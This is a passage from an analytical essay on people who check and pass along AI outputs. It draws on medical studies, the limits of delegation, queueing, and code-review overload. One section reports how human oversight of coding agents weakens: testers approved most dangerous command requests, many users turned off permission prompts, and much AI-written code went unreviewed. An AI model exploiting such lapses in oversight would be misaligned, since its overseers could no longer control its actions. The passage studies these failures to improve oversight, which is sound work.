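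These results show that a strong model can sometimes turn an argument into a formal proof without a person in between, but not whether a person would help. The 3 per cent score looks similar to the earlier success rates, but Bloom chose these problems for their difficulty, whereas Liu describes Problem 728 as minor and solvable by known methods. The models tested were also newer than GPT-5.2 Pro. A fair comparison would give the same model the same problems and budget, with and without a person passing its arguments to a separate prover. The person might well help in some cases, because Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model can find a correct argument and fail to formalise it. Their test counts that as a failure, but a person could take the argument to Aristotle or to an expert.

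Fixing the statements in advance doesn't always settle what a result means, either. Another Google DeepMind system searched for formal proofs of 353 statements based on Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom traced these nine to seven problems and found that only four were unambiguously solved. Whether one of the others was solved depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended.

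Larger projects have followed. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts on open questions from research papers. No one steered individual attempts, but people still assessed the results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days three were withdrawn because of a sign error and 14 needed revision. A checking agent that Liu helped to develop found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

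## Checking what passes through: errors caught and errors added

Lean's kernel can reject a bad proof without any risk of spoiling a good one, but a person checking other kinds of output can add errors as well as catch them. If the chemist reads through her toxicity scores, she may notice one that is far too low, but she may also discard a correct score because it surprised her. Her checking improves the results only if she removes more errors than she adds.

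### The break-even condition

Suppose a component gives the right output with probability a. The person checking it corrects a wrong output with probability c and spoils a right one with probability f. After the check, the share of right outputs is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without the check it was a, so checking helps only if

(1 − a)c > af

If a component is right 90 per cent of the time and a person spoils 5 per cent of its right outputs (f = 0.05), she spoils 45 of the 900 right ones in every 1,000 outputs. To reduce the total number of errors, she has to correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones, so c must exceed 0.45. If the component improves to 99 per cent and f stays the same, no checker can help, because she would spoil about 50 outputs and have only 10 errors to correct. Even someone who corrected every error would need an f below about 1 per cent.

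A useful checker can therefore become harmful without changing, because the component it checks has improved. Rearranging the condition shows that checking helps only while a is below c/(c + f). With c at 0.60 and f at 0.05, the limit is about 92 per cent.

In a relay, the errors that checkers add also accumulate. A person who checks five correct results in a row, with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling each, has a 23 per cent chance of spoiling at least one.

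The model treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Sending a poisonous solvent to the workshop is much worse than discarding a harmless one. If a missed error is k times as harmful as an added one, the condition becomes k(1 − a)c > af. With a at 0.99, c at 0.60 and f at 0.05, checking does more good than harm when k is above about 8.

The value of c depends on how well the person does on the cases the component gets wrong, so it can't be worked out from how well she does alone. If the same cases are hard for both her and the component, c may be low even if she is an excellent checker. Many experiments also record only whether people rejected a wrong output. Someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so the rejection rate is an upper limit on c.

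In each experiment below, a person judged the output of one AI system, or of something the researchers presented as one, so none of the experiments involved a true relay.

### Doctors with an AI adviser

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the simulation that comes closest to measuring the rates of both errors caught and errors added. The researchers put 38 physicians in a mock intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen showing AI advice. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments before and after seeing the advice. The researchers had made up the advice, and for two of the six patients they made it dangerous by recommending extreme overdoses or underdoses.

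The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. (The study's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, which includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion.) With c at 83 per cent and f at 29 per cent, checking helps only when fewer than 74 per cent of recommendations are safe.

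That judgement is too harsh on the physicians, because one who stops safe advice can still prescribe a safe dose herself, while an unsafe dose can kill. Even if 99 per cent of the advice were safe, the checks would be worthwhile if an unsafe dose did more than about 35 times the harm of a needless stop. However, Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses in their study may have made unsafe advice easier to reject than real errors would be.

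*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases, some with the assistant and some without. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and at least one was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When working without the assistant, the doctors could not look anything up, although they could in real practice. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

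When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8 per cent of the consultations where they could see its output, and in 38.8 per cent of those where it ran unseen in the background. The difference could be due to chance. But the 38.8 per cent is how often the doctors made the software's mistake independently, and a doctor who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

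Hospital records are much larger but harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have started checking less carefully. Fewer rejections reduce both f and c, and agreement rates alone can't show which fell more. Mortality did not change, but few scans would affect it.

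*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists. In a check for copying, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying in practice, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

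#### Older experiments

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, gave much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Checking helps if the AI is right less than |
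|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column applies the break-even condition to the other two. Since 70 per cent of the 40 suggestions were right, anyone who copied them all would have scored 70 per cent. On these figures the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 per cent and the very experienced about 71 per cent, so only the most experienced group did better than they would have by copying. The exact limits shouldn't be applied to clinical practice, because a 30 per cent error rate is far above that of software in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings.

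*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer study, gives some support to the pattern by experience. Radiology residents with more training had much lower odds of automation bias, but the study included only 20 residents, who read descriptions instead of images. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior readers may also gain the most from correct advice. Withholding AI from them therefore has a drawback too.

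People can also do worse with an AI than on their own. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. In a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below its unaided level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

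When people accept wrong advice from an AI, the cause may be how they take advice from anyone. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether the researchers said it came from an AI or from a human expert.

People can also fail to use good output. In a 2024 trial, 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the two groups spent about the same time per case. The physicians chose what to ask, so the result doesn't separate bad checking from bad questions, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But if people with access to a much more accurate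 model score barely higher than people without it, they are probably overruling or ignoring much of what it gets right.

### Radiologists who misjudge the evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied the mistakes people make when they combine an AI's output with their own judgement. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The averaged opinion of five specialists served as the right answer.

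The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, although their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. But the clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent.

The researchers explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

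log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the AI's evidence is also on a log scale. A person who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. The best-fitting model for the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the reverse of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on AI recommendations.

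The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 40 per cent, then sees that the AI's estimate is 30 per cent. Since 30 is well above 10, she takes this as further evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raises her estimate to about 50 per cent. She should have raised it to 72 per cent if the AI had detected something new to her, but kept it at 40 if the AI had responded to the same faint shadow she had already taken into account. Without knowing which is true, she can't tell whether she moved too little or too much.

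The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it confidently predicted that a disease was absent and did harm when its estimate was in the middle. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were correctly confident that nothing was there. So c and f vary from case to case, even for the same person, and a single average can hide a group of cases in which checking is clearly harmful.

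Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients would do best with either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, as under the deferral rule, and that few should get a radiologist with AI help. They expect this to change if people learn to combine the two properly. One exception already is *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), which reports gains both when an AI supported radiologists and when radiologists supported an AI.

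Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists trusted a machine too much, while Agarwal and colleagues found that they trusted one too little. Both can be right because the set-ups differed. Dratsch's participants saw one definite rating from a system that had just been correct ten times in a row, whereas Agarwal's saw probabilities from a real AI after studying 50 examples of its output. Radiologists also vary, and 48 per cent of those in Agarwal's sample improved with the AI.

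### Explanations and confidence scores

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are better at rejecting a system's bad answers when they can see why it gave them. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

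| Format | GPT-4's first answer was right | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Doctors followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Doctors who saw the ranked list followed wrong answers more often when the explanation was also wrong.

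Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped the doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain must have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found an advantage for that format, but no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the model was equally accurate in every format. The reasoning may have made doctors more willing to accept right answers, which would reduce f without changing c.

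The intensive-care physicians made little use of explanations. Their screen showed four kinds, including the data that had most influenced the advice. Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. These 19 looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or return to the patient's chart more often. The physicians probably rejected the unsafe doses because they had already settled on very different ones.

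Explanations of this sort probably help little because, as Sánchez points out, many are approximations that a second method produces after the prediction, and different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping anyone tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The AI in Agarwal's experiment gave radiologists a probability for each disease. When the probability was middling, radiologists performed worse than if they had ignored it, even though confidence scores should be simpler to use. An organisation could therefore show a checker only the confident predictions and let her judge the other cases unaided.

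### Whether the skill lasts

People may not get better at spotting a component's errors as they use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI had wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated the patients one after another and saw the results, which showed that all were equally sensitive. According to the paper's subtitle, physicians too "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

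#### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that checking skill will decline is much older than modern AI. Writing about factories, power plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the person with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest parts of the job, and the person no longer gets any practice on the easier parts.

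She argues that manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a machine for years may have a beginner's skill when taking over. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They can easily recall how the plant behaves only if they use that knowledge often. They also need time to work out what the plant is doing at that moment, and manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

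Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies showing that even a motivated person can't keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also sees a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions.

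She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. She proposed that operators regularly take manual control, if only for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most training, since their operators would get the least experience of things going wrong.

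A human relay handles every result, so she is never idle in the way a plant operator is. But pasting a result from one window to another gives her no more practice in judging it than copying numbers into a log would. The relay's position closely fits Bainbridge's remark that if a computer gives instructions and the operator simply acts as a "transducer", a device that converts one signal into another, the computer might as well operate a more reliable one.

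#### Detection rates in colonoscopy

For decades there was little direct evidence on whether working with AI weakens a doctor's skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. Sánchez reports that the study included only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

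Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the software may not be the cause. Sánchez mentions trends over time, the season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes. The mix of patients is a particular worry because once the software was available, doctors may have used it on some kinds of patients and not others. The researchers adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a later commentary, also advises caution about the finding.

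A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7, 31.5 and 30.0 per cent of colonoscopies in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

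This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, most of the extra growths the software found were small adenomas, so a doctor who relied on it might first lose the ability to find the smallest growths.

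Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after doctors no longer had the software, while the Polish doctors were measured when they were still using it for other patients. Doctors may look less carefully while they have regular help and recover when it stops. A relay who works with the same components every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Other evidence is mostly favourable but weak. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, but the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software did better when they later worked independently, but the study compared only six people.

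### Raising c and lowering f

A simple measure is to warn people that the component makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that this reduced how much non-experts adopted an AI's bias in experiments on a simulated medical task. Training may not be enough for experts. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, in which deliberately wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not show whether the course had helped.

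#### Judging first

The person can also record her own judgement before she sees the output. The chemist might write down which candidates she expects to be harmful and only then run the toxicity program. When the British breast-screening readers could see the AI's marks, they overlooked more of the cancers it had missed, which shows how much seeing the output early can impair a person's judgement.

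Judging first takes time, though, and doesn't guarantee a better final answer. Some radiologists in Agarwal's study always read an X-ray without the AI before reading it with the AI, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected quality. A person can form a sound opinion and then combine it badly with the AI's output.

The chemist can estimate her own c and f if she records her first judgement, the program's output and her final choice, and later learns the truth about some of the compounds. She will need many cases, because a good program makes few errors. Planting false outputs would speed this up, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it.

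#### Independent tests

When a component is very accurate, the main task is to reduce f. A second test can do this if the person overrules the component only when the test also disagrees with it. Suppose a component is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and the person objects to 60 per cent of its wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones. Acting alone, she would fix 60 errors if she always found the right answer, and add 495. Suppose the test objects to 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones, independently of her. If she overrules the component only when they both object, she would fix at most 48 errors and add about 25.

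This depends on the test failing for different reasons than the person and the component do. A laboratory measurement would qualify. A second toxicity program trained on the same data would probably repeat the first one's errors, and the chemist might take the matching result as confirmation.

#### Overruling only with extra information

The last measure is to let the person overrule a component only when she has information that it lacks. Suppose a component is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The person has such information in 100 of the cases, and the component is right in only 60 of these. She corrects 28 of its 40 errors and makes 6 right outputs wrong, a gain of 22. In the other 900 cases, the component is right 840 times. She corrects 18 of its 60 errors and makes 84 right outputs wrong, a loss of 66. The total therefore falls from 900 right answers to 856 if she checks everything, but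 rises to 922 if she leaves those 900 cases alone.

These numbers are invented, but Agarwal's experiment supports the idea behind them, because the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy and the AI's estimates did not.

People who merely disagree with a machine can easily persuade themselves that they know something it hasn't taken into account. A rule can require them to state the specific fact before they overrule the machine. The chemist could then overrule a toxicity score because the workshop heats the solvent to a temperature the program doesn't account for, but not because the score looks wrong to her. If she still doubts the score, she can send the compound for a laboratory test. Writing the fact down takes a moment and lets someone else check later whether the program left it out.

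## Delay and workload

While the chemist checks a score or writes down her reason for overruling it, the next component waits. How much this slows the team depends on how much of the job goes through her, how many systems she looks after at once, and how close she is to capacity.

### The part that stays slow

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a person's work takes up a share h of the original time and everything else becomes k times as fast, the job speeds up by a factor of

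1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a solvent search takes ten hours, one of which the chemist spends carrying, translating and checking results. If the components become ten times as fast, the other nine hours shrink to 54 minutes and the search takes 1 hour 54 minutes, making it about 5.3 times as fast as before. If they become 100 times as fast, the search takes about 1 hour 5 minutes, which is 9.2 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed ten, because the chemist's work still takes an hour.

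The law assumes her part of the work stays the same, which often isn't true. If a faster language model proposes twice as many candidates and she reads them all, her hour becomes two and the limit drops to five. Time that results spend unread on her screen counts too. If six results wait 20 minutes each, they add two hours to her original one, so the search can't take less than three hours.

The law also assumes that steps happen one at a time, but the chemist can start a second search while the components work on the first. No single search gets faster, but she completes more of them, up to eight in an eight-hour day if each needs an hour of her time.

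### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich and defines it as

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with it. If an AI agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can handle 30/5 + 1 = 7 such agents, because the person has time for the other six while one runs.

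Results vary widely with the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots tailed off at about eight.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that they never need help at the same moment, and that the person loses no time moving between them. The last assumption causes the most trouble. To estimate how many drones a pilot could supervise, *FleetScape* (2026) added five seconds to each interaction for regaining awareness of the situation. Someone returning to a coding agent may have to work out what it was doing and why. If that takes five minutes, each visit lasts ten, and the fan-out falls from seven to four.

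*ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once already felt burdened by coordinating and monitoring them. Developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) run three to eight agents at a time, but we can't infer from this how many they supervise well.

The fan-out of a true relay is usually lower, because the components stop whenever they have a result to pass on. If the toxicity program runs for two minutes and the chemist needs four to read and restate its output, the fan-out is 1.5, so a second search would have to wait for her. The robots and coding agents in these studies did not depend on a person to carry results between them. A survey of 1,488 workers by the consulting firm BCG is slightly more relevant, because it included people who use several AI tools. Hardman's *The Illusion AI Productivity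 Gains* reports that productivity rose with up to three tools and fell sharply from four. But the survey counted tools rather than handovers, and people who use many tools may do different work from those who use few.

### Waiting for a busy reviewer

Agents don't take turns as neatly as the fan-out formula assumes, so results sometimes queue. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ items an hour and λ items arrive. In the simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, the average time in hours from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

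W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who can handle 12 items an hour spends an average of five minutes on each. When six items arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(12 − 6) hours, or 10 minutes, including five minutes of waiting. When 11 arrive per hour, the average rises to 60 minutes, including 55 minutes of waiting. The wait is 11 times as long, although her workload has not quite doubled.

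The model assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary a lot, and that one person works through the items in order at a steady pace. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 items an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. Items wait longer if they arrive in bursts, for example because several agents finish overnight.

Switching between items adds the most delay when the reviewer is near her limit. If she needs an extra 30 seconds to get into each item, she can handle only 10.9 an hour. At six arrivals an hour, this raises the average delay from 10 minutes to about 12. At 11 an hour, her backlog keeps growing.

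In a relay, a job rejoins the queue each time a component finishes. A job that comes back four times spends a total of 40 minutes with the chemist if she receives six items per hour, and four hours if she receives 11.

Random timing also makes a fan-out of seven optimistic. If the agents' running times and the attention they need vary as in the queueing model, each agent waits about eight minutes per round for the person, and on average only 4.9 of the seven are running, not six. The person is still idle almost a fifth of the time, when no agent needs her.

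Queues matter much less when each system needs little help. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects. For 20 scenes, this took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes for one robot at a time. The system waited about 15 seconds on average for human input, but the robots succeeded less often than when the person guided them individually.

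### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software companies, where people review code written with AI. It is relevant to a relay's work of checking results, but not to carrying them between systems.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase, approximately, to AI.

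The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviewing changed as a result:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it, but this pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

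Review also became slower. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests recovered, but only because more of them received no written comment.

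He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. These measures would miss undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

This is fairly direct evidence of a human bottleneck in one company, although complexity that the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of the delay. Output still doubled because the company sent much of the work around the bottleneck. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

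### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of changes.

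| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | not measured |

The three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180 per cent in total, while releases rose by 30 per cent. The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they can't release software. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

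Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review, combine and release it. They fitted a formula in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort. With one choice of parameters, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent, whereas Amdahl's law with the same weights would allow it to quadruple. The researchers acknowledge that the model is highly simplified.

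They infer the bottleneck from this pattern and did not measure how long people spent on reviews. Other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines, though not the number of commits. A release can contain more changes than before, so software may improve faster without more releases. Releases also lag behind coding, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

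Developers may also have little reason to release more. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace with usage data. If users don't want more apps, faster reviewing won't help. The study therefore shows that large gains in coding shrink before release, but it gives weaker evidence than He and colleagues' study that human review is the reason.

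### What people do when they can't keep up

Some people approve requests without reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a study for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

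That decline suggests fatigue, but part of it may arise because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and so make up more of the later data. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6 per cent is far below the 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations that the intensive-care physicians stopped, and those physicians saw only six patients each.

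Other users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a standing permission for commands, often broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, a kind of setting one developer calls "YOLO mode".

Code can also go unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, though someone may have looked at them without recording it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. These figures don't show that overload was the cause, since many small projects have nobody else to review the code.

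A study of 224 organisations found less human review where there were more signs of AI automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports that human comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI. Busy reviewers may have had less time for everyone's code, or some of the apparently human code may have been AI-written.

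A more deliberate response is to choose what to read. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he reviews work by hand if it affects other teams.

People also handle work in batches, which reduces switching but adds delay. If a result arrives every ten minutes and the chemist waits until she has six, the results wait 25 minutes on average before she opens the first. She can instead read each result carefully in order of arrival and let the queue grow, which protects quality until someone needs the results.

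### Reducing the load

The simplest remedy is to start fewer agents, since an agent waiting in a queue produces nothing. Another is to add reviewers. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests moving resources to the late stages of software development. Adding a reviewer can help a lot when the first is near the limit. With 11 items arriving per hour, a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average time from 60 minutes to about six. Adding a second person is harder in a relay, because they would first have to learn what the first person knows about the job.

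*Risk-based sampling* means reading only the items most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 items are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults she sees when she has enough time but 30 per cent when she rushes. Rushing through all 100 items finds three faults. If a risk score puts eight of the ten faulty items in the riskier half, reading only that half carefully finds about five. It also halves the arrivals, from 11 an hour to 5.5, which cuts the average time to about nine minutes.

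Faults that the score misses can go unseen, as with the interval cancers to which the Swedish screening program gave low scores. The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the low-risk items. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of them are faulty, she needs to read about 300 and find no faults, so a sample of 20 is far too small.

*Automatic tests before human review* work well when the question has a definite answer, such as whether code runs or whether a chemical name belongs to a real compound. They may not reduce the number of items to review, because a component can repair a failed result and send it again, but cleaner items take less time to read. If the average review falls from five minutes to four, the reviewer can handle 15 items an hour instead of 12. With 11 items arriving each hour, the average time from arrival to completed review then drops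 from 60 minutes to 15.

Tests also leave the reviewer with fewer errors to find, and those that remain are probably harder to spot. She may then spoil good results more often than she corrects bad ones. Similarly, the software check that Anthropic prefers to permission requests may also block safe commands. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study, but Anthropic doesn't report how many safe ones it would have blocked.

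*Larger units of delegated work* reduce the number of interruptions. One developer saves big tasks for times when he will be distracted. While he wrote, his agents were reorganising the code of four projects, each taking one to two hours. Whether larger tasks increase the fan-out depends on how long the results take to review. An agent that runs for 30 minutes and needs five minutes of review plus five minutes of reorientation gives a fan-out of four. If the task and the review both double in length but reorientation still takes five minutes, the fan-out rises only to 60/15 + 1 = 5. If only the task doubles, the fan-out rises to seven.

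The drawback is that a mistake in the first few minutes can waste the whole run. Approving a plan before the agent starts reduces this risk, and people seem to take plans more seriously than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often, or they may contain more to disagree with. The chemist could likewise agree with the language model on which families of compounds to search before it proposes any candidates.

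## How human-AI teams score against their best member

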